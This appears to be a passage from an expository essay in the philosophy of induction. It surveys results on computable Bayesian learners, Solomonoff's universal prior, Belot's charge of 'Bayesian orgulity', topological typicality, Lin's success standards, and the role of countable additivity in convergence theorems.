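Juhl's second theorem in *Bayesianism and Reliable Scientific Inquiry* is that his completeness result fails for agents with computational limits. He calls Bayesianism "inductively incomplete" for such agents. Belot explains that in Gold's task Bayesian learning is essentially learning by enumeration, which means going through a list of hypotheses in a fixed order and always conjecturing the first that fits the data. A computer can do this only if it can check each hypothesis on the list against the data. No list that meets this condition contains all the self-describing streams. If one did, a computable predictor that always answers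 could use it to learn them all, which is impossible.

Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1988), in *Mechanical learners pay a price for Bayesianism*, had already isolated the cost of conditioning. They describe an inference problem for which the following are all true:

- Some Bayesian learner that no computer could simulate solves the problem.
- Some computable learner that is not Bayesian solves it.
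- Some computable learner behaves as a Bayesian on it.
- No computable Bayesian learner solves it.

An ideal Bayesian succeeds on this problem, and so does a non-Bayesian computer program, so neither conditioning nor the limit to computable methods is to blame on its own. A computer can also behave as a Bayesian on this problem, but if it does, it fails to reach the truth, which it could have reached by revising its hypotheses in some other way.

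### A theory that no computable Bayesian can test

Coherence also requires Bayesians to give a hypothesis a posterior of 0 as soon as the data contradict it. In *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, Kelly and Schulte (1995) describe a hypothesis for which this requirement is a problem for a computable reasoner. A computable method can refute the hypothesis if it is false, although no program can work out what it predicts.

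In a simplified version, each observation reports one statement of arithmetic, such as "some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes", as true or false. If the statement is that some number has a certain property, a report of "true" also includes the smallest such number. Every statement comes up eventually, in a fixed order, and H is the hypothesis that all the reports are correct. H therefore determines every observation, but no program can compute all the truths of arithmetic.

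To test H, the method compares the reports with one another. Suppose one report is that some number has property F, and that 17 is the smallest. A later report will cover the simpler statement "17 has F". If that report is "false", it contradicts the first, and the method rejects H. If it is "true" but 17 does not have F, the later report is an incorrect report about a simpler statement. Incorrect reports that no number has F lead to contradictions or simpler incorrect reports in the same way. The method can check the simplest statements by direct calculation, so any incorrect report eventually leads it to reject H. If all the reports are correct, it never rejects H.

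The rejection may come thousands of observations after the first false report. A coherent Bayesian must give H probability 0 as soon as she sees a false report, because the report contradicts H. If her posterior for H would approach 1 were H true, it must be positive for runs of correct reports of any length and 0 for every run containing a false one. A program that could calculate her posteriors could therefore find all the truths of arithmetic by searching for runs of reports that left H with a positive probability. No program can find them all, so no program can calculate her posteriors.

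Kelly and Schulte's theorem goes further and excludes every Bayesian whose posteriors are definable in arithmetic, even if no computer could calculate them. If such a Bayesian gave H any positive prior probability, conditioning would take her posterior to 1 if H were true and to 0 otherwise, which the theorem shows is impossible. She must therefore give H probability zero from the start, and no evidence will change her mind. Yet she is still certain of reaching the truth about H, because she is certain that H is false. Kelly and Schulte leave readers to decide whether requiring success on every stream is too strict or requiring only success with probability one is too lenient.

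In this case, insisting on coherence makes the inquirer less reliable, because it forces them to dismiss H in advance even though they could test it by tolerating a temporary incoherence. A Bayesian might reply that coherence is an ideal, and that nobody expects real people to notice every contradiction at once, but the problem here is with the ideal itself.

The example is also far from ordinary science, and Kelly and Schulte leave open whether any hypothesis of real scientific interest behaves like theirs. Their construction needs infinitely many possible observations at each stage. When there are only finitely many, as in a binary stream, the result is different. If a hypothesis fixes every observation and a computable method can refute it in this way, then a program can calculate all its predictions.

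### Solomonoff's universal prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that a single prior could cover every computable pattern. One prior he suggested is a weighted average of all computable probability measures, each with a positive weight. The average includes each computable stream as the measure that gives that stream probability 1.

If the data come from any of these measures, the average's probabilities for the next digit almost surely converge to that measure's. This follows from Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, because the average gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under any of the measures.

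There is also a guarantee for every individual stream. The logarithmic loss of a prediction is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the digit that came next. The loss is one bit when p is 1/2 and zero when p is 1. If a computable predictor has weight w in the average, the average's total loss never exceeds that predictor's by more than log₂(1/w), on any stream. Suppose the predictor that gives probability 1 to each digit of the alternating stream has weight 1/1,024. The average then loses at most 10 bits in total on that stream, so it can give the next digit a probability of 1/2 or less at most ten times. Laplace's rule loses at least 1,000 bits on the first 1,000 digits of the same stream.

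One objection is that nature may not be computable. Mark Schervish joked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature was not under the same computability restrictions as statisticians. Sterkenburg considers a reply in the spirit of Reichenbach, who wanted to show that induction succeeds if any method does. People can only use computable predictors, and the average does nearly as well as any of them, even on uncomputable streams. This would be an impressive defence of induction, but people can't use the average because it is itself uncomputable.

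But the average is not computable. If it were, Putnam's construction would produce a computable stream on which the average never gave the next digit a probability above 1/2, so its total loss would grow without bound. But that stream would have positive weight in the average, so the total loss would also be bounded, a contradiction.

Another of Solomonoff's proposals, which Leonid Levin made precise around 1970, is meant to avoid this contradiction by weakening the computability requirement. A program only has to approximate the prior probabilities from below, and it need not bound the error. The probabilities of the two ways to continue a run of digits may also add up to less than the probability of the run. This wider class of priors has a universal member, unlike the class of computable priors.

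Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, argues that diagonalization still defeats this strategy. To predict the next digit with such a prior, we divide one prior probability by another. As a program improves its estimates of both, the ratio may go up or down, so the program can approach the right value only by revising its answer an unknown number of times. If we allow predictors of this kind, Putnam's construction applies to them too. It produces a stream that the universal prior fails to predict but another predictor of the same kind gets right.

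Solomonoff's approach also gives more weight to patterns that short programs can produce, and its supporters see this as a foundation for Occam's razor. But a program's length depends on the programming language, so people who choose different languages start with different priors. Changing the language changes the loss on any stream by at most a fixed amount, but that amount may be large compared with the data anyone will ever have.

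### No free lunches

No computable predictor can succeed on every computable stream. Belot (2020) shows in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* that, for every method, failure is incomparably more common than success, and that no method dominates all the others.

His argument about computable predictors that always answer turns Putnam's construction into a game in which two players take turns adding digits to a stream. One player tries to make the predictor do badly. On each of her turns, she adds the opposite of what it predicts, digit by digit, until its success rate is below one third. If it got all of the first 100 digits right, she needs 201 more. Her opponent can add as many digits that the predictor gets right as he likes on each turn, but she can always bring the rate down again, and a program can choose her moves. In this sense, the computable streams on which the predictor does better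 than chance in the long run form a very small class.

In his essay on objectivity, Belot uses "bias" for any factual or methodological commitment that a person brings to an inquiry, and he thinks that inquiry without bias is impossible. A natural defence of a bias is that it will wash out with enough data. This defence works on computable streams for an ideal Bayesian who gives each of them a positive probability, but a computable Bayesian always has some bias that does not wash out on some computable stream. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) points out that standard Bayesian learning does not allow new hypotheses, so she cannot correct the bias by adding one during the inquiry.

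## Is it a fault to be certain of one's own success?

Anyone with a computable prior can apply Putnam's construction to it and produce a stream of digits that she will never learn to predict. She also gives that stream probability zero, because she never gives its next digit a probability above 1/2. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot argues that this kind of confidence is a fault in Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. His argument also applies to ideal reasoners without computational limits, and it relies on a question that no method can decide.

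### Changing one's mind for ever

Belot asks whether the stream belongs to a set R that is countable and dense, meaning that every finite run of digits begins some stream in R. His examples are the eventually constant streams, the periodic streams, and the binary expansions of rational numbers. Here R will be the set of streams with only finitely many ones, which is also countable and dense. Every finite run of digits begins some stream in R and, since R is countable, uncountably many streams outside it, so no finite amount of data settles the question.

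His standard of success is undemanding. The posterior for R must eventually stay at or above one half if the stream is in R, and below one half if it is not.

Someone who is certain that a coin is fair gives R probability zero and never reconsiders, so she is wrong on every stream in R and right on all the others. Belot calls a prior open-minded about R if, whatever digits a person has seen, some continuation would bring her posterior for R to at least one half and another would bring it below one half.

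His example of an open-minded prior mixes a fair coin with a list of the streams in R. The first stream on the list gets 9/10 of the list's probability, the second 9/100, the third 9/1,000 and so on. Suppose Petra gives half her prior probability to the coin and half to the list. To order the list, she writes 0, 1, 2, 3, … in binary, reverses the digits of each number and follows them with endless zeros. The first stream is all zeros, the second is 1, 0, 0, 0, … and the third is 0, 1, 0, 0, ….

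Someone who wants her to keep changing her mind can show her these data:

1. The first digit is a 1. This rules out the most probable stream on her list, and her posterior for R falls from 0.5 to 0.15.
2. Three zeros follow, as on the second stream on the list, and raise her posterior to 0.59.
3. A 1 at digit 5 rules out that stream too. Her posterior falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.
4. Another 52 zeros bring it back up to 0.56.
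5. Then comes another 1, and so on without end.

The next round takes about 480 quadrillion zeros because the later members of Petra's list have so little probability. Other open-minded priors change sides much sooner, as Quentin's prior B did on the stream of squares.

Belot says that a stream "flummoxes" a prior if it makes the posterior cross one half infinitely often. He credits the construction to a 1989 paper by Kelly and Glymour. The construction is the demon argument with posteriors in place of plain verdicts.

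Priors that are not open-minded fail too. After some run of digits, such a prior yields the same verdict on R whatever digits follow. Some streams that begin with that run are in R and others are not, so the verdict is wrong for some of them. Belot shows that the failure set of every prior is dense, which means no finite run of data can rule out failure.

### How common are these streams?

Belot uses a topological notion of size to measure how common the failures are. A set of streams is nowhere dense if every finite run of digits can be extended to a longer finite run that no stream in the set begins with. A meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and a property is typical if the streams that lack it form a meagre set.

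Every countable set of streams is meagre, but so are some uncountable ones. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, gives the example of the set of streams whose digits come in equal pairs, such as 00 11 11 00 …. Any finite run of digits can be extended to include an unequal pair, and no stream that begins with the extended run is in the set.

The Banach–Mazur game is a more intuitive test of whether a set is meagre. Two players take turns adding blocks of digits to a stream, as in Belot's later argument about computable predictors. The first player wants the finished stream to be in the set, and the second wants to keep it out. The set is meagre if and only if the second player has a strategy that always wins.

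Suppose the first player wants a stream that does not flummox Petra. On each turn, the second player adds one block that brings Petra's posterior for R to at least one half, and then another that brings it below one half. Both blocks exist because Petra is open-minded. The finished stream flummoxes her whatever the first player does, so the streams that don't flummox her form a meagre set. The same reasoning applies to every open-minded prior, so each of them fails on typical streams.

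Petra nevertheless gives the flummoxing streams probability zero. Her posterior can keep returning to one half only if the data keep matching streams on her list for long stretches, and the coin makes that very improbable. After the 1 at digit 5, for example, she gave the next 52 zeros a probability of about one in two quadrillion.

Topological size and probability often differ in this way. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair gives probability 1 to the proportion of ones approaching one half, but the streams on which this happens form a meagre set. In the game, the second player can keep the stream out of that set by adding, on every turn, ones until the proportion exceeds 0.9 and then zeros until it is below 0.1.

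### The charge of arrogance

Belot concedes that none of this makes Bayesians less reliable than other people. The argument works as well against any open-minded method that gives plain verdicts. For instance, the rule that goes by the latest digit never stops changing its answer on streams with infinitely many zeros and infinitely many ones, which are typical. Since no other method could have succeeded, the Bayesians have done nothing wrong by Kelly's standard.

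Belot's complaint is about their opinion of their own prospects. It has four premises:

- On this question, every open-minded prior fails on typical streams.
- A person with such a prior can follow the proof, so she can know this.
- The convergence theorem still requires her to give failure probability zero.
- Someone who knows that failure is typical may reasonably have some doubt about her success.

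Belot concludes that Bayesianism rules out a reasonable kind of modesty. A person might think that her method suits the question well but might still fail. A Bayesian cannot coherently think both, because choosing a method means choosing a prior, and no countably additive prior assigns positive probability to its own failure here.

Changing the prior doesn't help. The fair-coin prior fails only on R, which is countable. Suppose someone who holds this prior moves 1% of her probability to the streams in R, giving each of them a share. She will now succeed on all of them, but the change may make her open-minded, as it does with Belot's list. If it does, her failure set goes from meagre to topologically typical.

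She could also take precautions against particular dangers. If she suspects that some process will produce flummoxing streams, she can give 1% of her prior to that process. By the convergence theorem, she is then certain of success on that process as well, but other streams will flummox her new prior. She can prepare in this way for any danger she can describe with a probability measure, but she can never give positive probability to the claim that some danger remains.

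Brian Skyrms had already answered a more general version of this worry in 1984. He argued that a Bayesian's prior records what she believes, and she does believe that the actual stream lies outside her failure set, so she should not ask why she ought to believe it. Skyrms is right about what coherence requires, but Belot objects that coherence requires too much.

### Could Bayesians set these cases aside?

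One reply is that the failure set is a collection of sceptical scenarios, which people may ignore just as they ignore the possibility that a demon controls their senses. Belot answers that these streams are unlike sceptical scenarios because the person observes every digit correctly and the data eventually rule out every stream but the true one. If her prior gives every finite run of digits a positive probability, her posterior concentrates ever more tightly around the true stream. She fails only on the question of whether that stream belongs to R. Huttegger gives a different reply, that nobody ever observes a whole infinite stream.

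Another reply is that rational people should not have open-minded priors about such questions. Belot finds this strange. He imagines someone who every second receives a digit showing which of two points on Hyperion, a moon of Saturn, is closer to Saturn's centre. She wants to know whether the whole sequence is periodic.

She thinks the motion is probably chaotic but may be periodic in some very complicated way. Either kind of sequence could look like the other for a long time. It is hard to see why rationality should require her to treat some finite run of data as settling the matter, whatever she observes later.

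Belot also has an example that doesn't depend on open-mindedness. A forecaster announces a probability of snow each day. The days fall into two groups, those on which she gave snow a probability of at least one half and those on which she gave it less. She is well calibrated in this sense if, in both groups, the difference between her average forecast and the proportion of days on which it snowed goes to zero. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that every Bayesian forecaster gives probability zero to failing this test.

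Yet every Bayesian forecaster fails this test on typical streams. In the Banach–Mazur game, the second player makes it snow exactly when the forecaster's probability of snow is below one half. The forecasts are then too high by at least 0.5 on days when the forecaster expected snow, and too low by more than 0.5 on the other days. By playing long enough on every turn, the second player can repeatedly push at least one of the averages more than 0.25 from zero. Bayesians would therefore still face this version of the charge if open-minded priors were banned.

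### Does topological size bear on belief?

The fourth premise assumes that topological size is a reason for doubt. In a passage that Zaffora Blando quotes, Huttegger denies this. He says that topology is a theory of closeness and limits and probability is a theory of rational belief, so we should not expect a general principle to connect them as Belot's argument requires.

*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Jessi Cisewski et al., 2018) goes further, arguing that Belot's topological conditions defeat themselves because they demand extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. On typical streams, the proportion of ones never converges, and keeps coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. Someone who gave every typical property a high probability would have to expect this of every coin she tossed. But anyone who thinks that the tosses are independent and the bias is constant is certain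 that the proportion will converge.

This is a good objection to the principle that typical properties deserve high probability. Belot needs only the weaker claim that a person who knows that failure is typical may give it some probability above zero. But without the stronger principle, it is less clear why it should matter that failure is typical. Huttegger can say that a person who thinks the data come from a coin has no reason to worry about streams that a coin would almost never produce, however large a set they form topologically.

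One of Belot's results seems to connect the two notions. If a set of streams is meagre, typical priors give it probability zero. So although Petra is certain that nothing will flummox her, typical priors give probability 1 to the set of streams that flummox her. "Typical" again has its topological meaning, now applied to the space of priors, so the result won't persuade anyone who doubts that topology should guide belief. Some priors, such as the fair-coin prior, also give probability 1 to Petra's success.

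The charge is stronger without the claim about the topological size of the set of dangerous streams. Petra can prove that no amount of data will rule out her failure, and that no method could guarantee her success. Most people in that position would want to leave some room for failure. A Bayesian can't, whether the set is large or small.

### Where the clash begins

Zaffora Blando asks for which questions a Bayesian's certainty of success conflicts with topological typicality, without taking a side on whether the charge is fair. Her positive results mostly concern priors with full support, which give every finite run of digits a positive probability. The results cover estimates of quantities as well as answers to yes-or-no questions.

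If a quantity varies continuously with the data, a person with such a prior converges to the truth on every stream. One example is the number between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion is the stream. After ten digits, she knows that number to within 1/1,024.

For the next class of problems, success is typical but no longer certain on every stream. This class contains all hypotheses that are verifiable, refutable or decidable in the limit, and quantities such as the largest gap between any two prices in a share's history. The proof uses René Baire's theorem that functions which are only slightly discontinuous are still continuous at typical streams. Wherever such a function is continuous, a person's estimates converge to its true value.

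If some method can decide a yes-or-no question in the limit, every prior with full support succeeds on typical streams. The clash can therefore arise for these priors only when no method can decide the question in the limit, as with the question of whether a stream has finitely many ones.

Beyond that boundary, Zaffora Blando finds questions that cause typical failure even for priors that are not open-minded about them. For any computable prior with full support, one such question is whether the stream is Martin-Löf random for that prior. A person with that prior gives "yes" probability 1 at the start and ever after, but she is right only on the random streams, which form a meagre set. A simpler example, for someone certain that a coin is fair, is whether the proportion of ones will approach one half. So the clash is more widespread than Belot's examples suggest. Zaffora Blando adds that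 no prior can be open-minded about every question, so even the priors that Belot finds attractive are closed-minded about something.

For a large class of computable problems below the boundary, she can also name a typical set of streams on which the person succeeds, the 1-generic streams. A stream is 1-generic if, for every hypothesis that a program could verify from the data if it were true, some finite run of the stream's digits either verifies the hypothesis or rules it out. The stream of endless zeros is not 1-generic, because "a 1 will occur" is false on it but no finite number of zeros rules it out.

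This makes typical success a weaker answer to sceptics about induction. On a 1-generic stream, finite data eventually settle every hypothesis of this kind, so the person never has to generalize from a pattern that might break later. No computable stream is 1-generic, so the guarantee leaves out the alternating stream, the digits of π and every other stream a program could generate. Ignoring such streams because they are topologically atypical is no better than ignoring them because they have probability zero.

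### Modesty from a set of priors

Brian Weatherson proposed in 2015 that Bayesians respond to Belot by adopting imprecise probabilities, represented by a set of priors. A small example, not Weatherson's own, shows how this could make room for doubt.

Suppose a person's set of priors contains the fair-coin prior and Petra's mixture of the coin and the list. On any stream in R, the fair-coin prior gives R probability zero forever, while the mixture's posterior probability for R approaches 1, so the person's opinion about R never narrows to the truth. Since the mixture initially gives R probability 1/2, the person's probability that their opinion will fail to converge ranges from 0 to 1/2, and they can admit that they may fail.

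But each prior in the set still gives probability 1 to its own posteriors reaching the truth. Doubt about the whole set arises only because one prior gives positive probability to streams on which the other fails. If she replaced the fair-coin prior with a mixture that gave the list a probability of 1%, the two priors would give probability zero to the same events, and both would give probability 1 to the whole set succeeding. With finitely many priors, this kind of modesty requires including one that fails on a set of streams to which another gives positive probability.

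Other replies drop countable additivity, an assumption of the convergence theorem that makes the certainty compulsory.

### Aiming for the best available guarantee

Learning theorists face unsolvable problems too. In *Unified Inductive Logic* (2024), Lin proposes a general rule for them, "strive for the highest achievable", which means that an inquirer should find out which standards of success some method can meet, and then meet the highest of them. Lin applies the rule to statistics as well, where the highest standard is a guarantee of reaching the exact truth. If no method can meet that standard, the next highest is a high chance of reaching the exact truth, and after that a high chance of coming close.

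In his earlier work on ravens, Lin ranks nine standards, each combining a requirement about where a method succeeds with one about how it succeeds. The strictest requirement about where is success in every possible world. A weaker one is success in almost every world, which means that, for each answer, the worlds in which the method fails must form a nowhere dense set among the worlds in which that answer is true. Between these two is success in almost every world on a "maximal domain", which means that no other method succeeds in all the same worlds and more.

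The strictest requirement on how a method converges is that it never gives a false answer and never withdraws an answer. "Stable" convergence requires only that the method never abandons a true answer once it has given it. The weakest option imposes no such requirement.

Lin applies the ranking to the problem in which a demon may be hiding a nonblack raven. No method solves this problem in every world. If not all ravens are black, a nonblack one could still turn up after any finite run of data, so the worlds in which the demon keeps it hidden are nowhere dense among those in which the answer is "not all". The highest standard any method can meet here is stable convergence in almost every world on a maximal domain, and the rule "answer 'all black' until a nonblack raven appears" meets it.

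A method that goes against induction can't be stable if it succeeds in almost every world. Suppose a method answers "not all" before it has seen any nonblack raven. If it succeeds in almost every world in which all ravens are black, it must switch to "all black" after some further run of data without a nonblack raven. But those data could come from a world in which not all ravens are black. In that world the method had the true answer and gave it up, so it is not stable.

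On Belot's question, no method meets even the lowest of the nine standards. Suppose a method succeeded on almost all streams in R and on almost all streams outside it. There would then be a finite run of digits after which it succeeded on every stream in R, and a continuation of that run after which it succeeded on every stream outside R as well. After that continuation, it would decide the question in the limit, which the demon argument shows is impossible. Testing each answer separately matters because a method that always answered "infinitely many ones" would be right on typical streams but wrong on every stream in R.

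Lin calls his account "silent" on problems this hard, but he expects that there are other standards worth adding. Verification in the limit would be a natural standard for "finitely many ones". It would distinguish Quentin's prior B, which meets it, from Petra's prior A, which does not, although Quentin and Petra are equally certain of success.

Lin's proposal narrows the gap between the two traditions, since learning theorists who accept it no longer insist on success in every possible world. They still define the exceptions without using anyone's prior, and they don't have to believe that the exceptions won't occur. Lin warns against ignoring a world because it is topologically negligible, since each world, taken alone, is negligible by that test.

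He also recommends his standards to Bayesians. In his example, a person gives "all ravens are black" a prior probability of one half. She expects black ravens and other objects equally often if the hypothesis is true, and black ravens, nonblack ravens and other objects equally often if it is false. After n observations without a nonblack raven, her posterior for the hypothesis is 1/(1 + (2/3)ⁿ), which is 0.983 after ten. This prior meets the highest available standard.

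But meeting the standard does not make her more modest. To meet it, her posterior for "all black" must approach 1 on every stream without a nonblack raven. If she gave the demon's worlds a prior probability of 1%, her posterior would not approach 1 on some of those streams, because the data could never rule the demon out. She must therefore be certain from the start that no demon will hide nonblack ravens from her forever. An ordinary Bayesian may doubt this, just as she may doubt that tossing a coin will ever reveal whether it is a nickel or a quarter. Someone who simply follows the rule may doubt it too, because the rule does not require an opinion about the demon.

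## How much of the guarantee comes from countable additivity?

A Bayesian can give positive probability to her own failure to converge to the truth only by giving up countable additivity. This rule about infinite sums of probabilities also constrains how she learns from evidence. If she starts with a positive probability that all ravens are black, the rule requires that probability to approach 1 as she sees more and more ravens, all of them black.

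### Why late counterexamples must be unlikely

Suppose Petra gives probability 1/2 to "all ravens are black" and 1/2 to a nonblack raven turning up at some point. The first nonblack raven could be the first bird she sees, the second, the third, and so on. By countable additivity, the probabilities of these possibilities add up to 1/2, so the probability that the first nonblack raven turns up after the nth bird falls towards zero as n grows. Petra therefore considers a very late first counterexample very improbable before she has seen any birds. Each black raven she sees rules out an early counterexample, and soon only the improbable late ones remain as alternatives to "all ravens are black". Pomatto and Sandroni (2017), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference*, explain in this way why countably additive priors lead to inductive confidence.

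Petra can spread the 1/2 thinly over the possible positions of the first nonblack raven. If she gives the kth position probability 1/2 × 1/(k(k + 1)), the probability that the first nonblack raven comes after the nth position is 1/2 × 1/(n + 1), and her posterior for "all black" after n black ravens is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 0.91 after nine black ravens and 0.99 after ninety-nine. With a thinner spread she would learn more slowly, but with any countably additive spread her posterior would still approach 1 if every raven she saw was black.

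Quentin also gives probability 1/2 to "all black" and 1/2 to "a nonblack raven at some point", but zero to the first nonblack raven being any particular bird. His prior violates countable additivity, because countably many zeros add up to zero and not to 1/2. It obeys the same rule for finite collections of events, so it is finitely additive. After a million black ravens, he has ruled out a million possibilities with a combined probability of zero, so his posterior for "all black" is still 1/2. It will stay there as long as the ravens are black.

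The trouble can arise even without the zero probabilities. Someone who averages Petra's prior with Quentin's gives every possible time a positive probability. Her probability for "all black" starts at 1/2 and rises with each black raven, but it never goes above 2/3.

### Does the axiom need an argument?

Quentin treats the time of the first nonblack raven like the winning number in a fair lottery with one ticket for every positive integer. Bruno de Finetti thought that a rational person could consider such a lottery fair. Nielsen and Stewart explain in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that countable additivity rules this out. The tickets' probabilities would have to add up to one, but equal probabilities add up to zero if each is zero and to infinity otherwise. De Finetti claimed only that people may violate countable additivity, not that they must.

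Juhl and Kelly (1994) take the sceptic's side in *Realism, Convergence, and Additivity*. They describe a coherent person who gives a simple universal hypothesis probability zero only if the data refute it. She still fails to find the truth about it on uncountably many data streams, although a trivial method succeeds on all of them. She gives the set of these streams probability zero, and Juhl and Kelly point out that this depends on countable additivity.

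An invented example shows how this can happen. Petra now records each raven's sex as well as its colour. If all ravens are black, she expects the sexes to behave like tosses of a fair coin. If some are not, she thinks each raven is male with probability 0.9, and she spreads her probability over the time of the first nonblack raven as before. Suppose every raven she sees is black and male. After n birds her odds for "all black" are (n + 1) × (5/9)ⁿ, so her posterior is 0.03 after ten and 0.0002 after twenty. She approaches certainty that some raven is not black, although she sees only black ones. The same happens on every stream of black ravens in which the proportion of males approaches a limit of at least three quarters.

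Petra gives this failure set probability zero, because she is certain that half the ravens will be male if all are black. But another person could agree with her about every finite run of observations and have the same posterior for "all black" after each run, yet give the failure set probability 1/2. No finite run would count against that probability, since any run of black ravens can continue with mostly males. This person's opinions are strange, but only countable additivity excludes them. Petra's certainty of success therefore doesn't follow from her opinions about anything she could observe.

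Kelly returned to the subject in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*. If countable additivity determines whether evidence can make someone confident of a universal law, its defenders need an argument that addresses induction. Mathematical convenience doesn't address induction, but Easwaran notes in *Why Countable Additivity?* that people often justify the axiom by its results, because much of the standard mathematics of probability depends on it.

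Another defence of countable additivity uses bets. Quentin considers $0.50 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if a nonblack raven ever appears, so he buys one. For every n, he also considers it fair to give away a ticket that pays $1 if the nth raven is the first nonblack one, so he gives all of these away. If a nonblack raven appears, he collects $1 on the ticket he bought and pays $1 on one he gave away. If none appears, he collects and pays nothing. Either way he loses $0.50. The obvious reply is that nobody can make infinitely many bets. With any finite number, he might still win, because the first nonblack raven could come after all the ravens covered by the tickets he gave away.

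The axiom's defenders also have to explain why countably many events of probability zero can never together make up a certainty, since everyone accepts that uncountably many can. For example, a fair coin gives every single infinite stream of tosses probability zero and the set of all streams probability one. Easwaran reports that Andrei Kolmogorov endorsed additivity for countable collections but not for larger ones, and the coin example is a good reason to exclude the larger ones.

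Savage did not require countable additivity in his theory of rational preference. Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, argues that Savage's reason for leaving it out is inconclusive, so the omission does not settle the dispute either.

However, Quentin gives probability zero to a nonblack raven among the next trillion birds, and he would bet against one at any odds. Someone who simply had no idea when a counterexample might turn up would hardly be so sure that none of those birds will be one.

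### What survives without it

Quentin's confidence about the next trillion ravens is an instance of Pomatto and Sandroni's "Pragmatic Induction Theorem". If a coherent prior gives a law positive probability, then for any fixed k, the probability that the next k observations will follow the law approaches 1 as the data continue to follow it. The prior does not have to be countably additive.

The main idea of the proof is short and uses no infinite sum. Suppose someone gives "all ravens are black" probability 1/2. Her prior probability for n black ravens in a row can only fall as n grows, and never below 1/2. Whenever she gives the next raven a probability below 0.99 of being black, the probability of the run falls by more than 1%. A 69th such forecast would take it below 1/2, so on a stream of black ravens she makes at most 68 of them.

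Pomatto and Sandroni connect this result with de Finetti's view that conditional probability is enough to solve the problem of induction. According to Howson's *Beyond Finite Additivity* (2024), de Finetti also held that finite additivity gives strong enough versions of the convergence theorems about repeated independent trials. Without countable additivity, a Bayesian can't go from a conclusion about the next trillion cases to one about all future cases.

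Pomatto and Sandroni describe that step with two axioms. They imagine a person with a countable list of laws, each of them a single data stream such as endless zeros. He gives every law a positive probability, and he also gives a positive probability to the data following no law at all. Their axioms say what he must come to believe when the data do follow a law:

- Induction in the sense of Hume: his probability that the data follow some law approaches 1.
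- Induction in the sense of Goodman: his probability for the true law, on the assumption that there is one, approaches 1.

A person can satisfy either axiom without the other. Suppose the laws are "all black" and, for each n, "black before the nth raven and nonblack from then on". The average of Petra's and Quentin's priors always gives probability 1 to there being a law, but its posterior for the right one stays below 2/3 on a stream of black ravens. For the opposite failure, Pomatto and Sandroni take two priors that match on the probability of every finite run. One is countably additive and gives probability 1 to there being a law, while the other gives this probability 0. A person who averages them can identify the law if there is one, but his probability that there is one stays at 1/2.

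Their "Structure Theorem" shows that a prior satisfies both axioms if and only if it is countably additive on the events built from finite runs and individual laws. This is because the posterior for a law is its prior probability divided by the prior probability of the run so far. This ratio approaches 1 only if the probability that the data follow the law for n steps and then depart from it goes to zero as n grows, which is what countable additivity secured for Petra. The theorem makes the sceptics' suspicion precise, since assuming countable additivity on these events amounts to assuming that induction will succeed in both senses.

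However, dropping countable additivity does not by itself make a Bayesian doubt that they will learn the truth. Pomatto and Sandroni construct a prior that violates the axiom but still assigns probability one to discovering whether the data follow a law.

### Permission to doubt

In *Bayesian Humility*, Elga (2016) answers Belot's charge that Bayesians must be certain of their own success. The convergence theorem forces this certainty only on people who accept countable additivity, so a Bayesian who requires only finite additivity can regard even extreme humility as rational.

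An example simplified from *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows how badly convergence can fail without countable additivity. Quentin watches a machine that tosses a fair coin and prints the results as zeros and ones. He gives probability 1/2 to the machine tossing the coin forever and 1/2 to it stopping at some point and printing only zeros from then on. He treats the stopping time as a fair lottery over the positive integers, so for every n, he gives probability zero to the machine having stopped by the nth digit. Both halves of his prior therefore give every run of n digits the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ, and no run is evidence for one over the other. His posterior for "only finitely many ones will occur" stays at 1/2 even after a thousand zeros, and he is certain from the start that he will never learn the answer.

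Cisewski and colleagues objected that the agent in Elga's example doubts she will converge to the truth about one hypothesis but is certain she will about related ones. Nielsen and Stewart reply that Belot needs to claim only that such doubt is permissible, just as de Finetti claimed only permissibility for his lottery. One permissible prior that includes some doubt would then be an adequate answer to the objection.

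Nielsen and Stewart also prove that much more doubt is coherent. Mixing any countably additive prior with a finitely additive measure that gives probability 1 to every typical set of streams yields a prior that gives positive probability to each of its own failure sets that is typical. They also show that a person's probabilities for all finite runs, such as those of a fair coin, can be extended to a prior that gives every typical set probability 1. She would then forecast any bounded stretch of digits just as someone who believes the coin is fair would, yet she would be certain that the proportion of ones will never settle down. Their reply works even for those who think topology bears on belief, though Nielsen and Stewart have some sympathy with the view that it does not.

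### Doubt that ends in false certainty

Gong and colleagues deny that such priors are modest. For example, a mixture could give weight 0.9 to Petra's uniform prior over a coin's bias and weight 0.1 to a measure U of the first kind. U gives every event probability 0 or 1, and every typical set probability 1. Under hypothesis H, the proportion of ones keeps swinging all the way between 0 and 1. H is typical, so U gives it probability 1, while the uniform prior gives it probability 0. The mixture therefore gives H prior probability 0.1.

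For each n, U gives probability 1 to exactly one run of n digits. Together these runs form a single special stream, although U gives that stream itself probability zero. As soon as the data depart from the special stream, U no longer affects the posterior for H, which becomes 0 and stays there. So the person initially gives probability 0.1 to the outcome that H is true but she becomes certain it is false.

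Gong and colleagues call a stream "deceptive" when it has this effect. Once she is certain, she will bet against H at any odds, and her initial 0.1 makes no difference to those bets. She can't tell whether her certainty is mistaken.

Oddly, she gives probability zero to this having happened by any particular date. At every stage, she gives a probability of more than 0.1 to the data still matching the special stream, and if they match for long enough, she will be almost certain of H. Her expected posterior for H is 0.1 at every stage, although the posterior itself ends at 0 on every stream but one. Countable additivity excludes this combination.

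Gong and colleagues do not know whether their result extends to Nielsen and Stewart's other construction, in which the person gives finite runs the same probabilities as the fair coin does. They object instead that such a person is certain of H from the start and no data can change her mind. If she gives weight 0.9 to the fair coin and 0.1 to this prior, her posterior for H stays at 0.1 whatever she observes.

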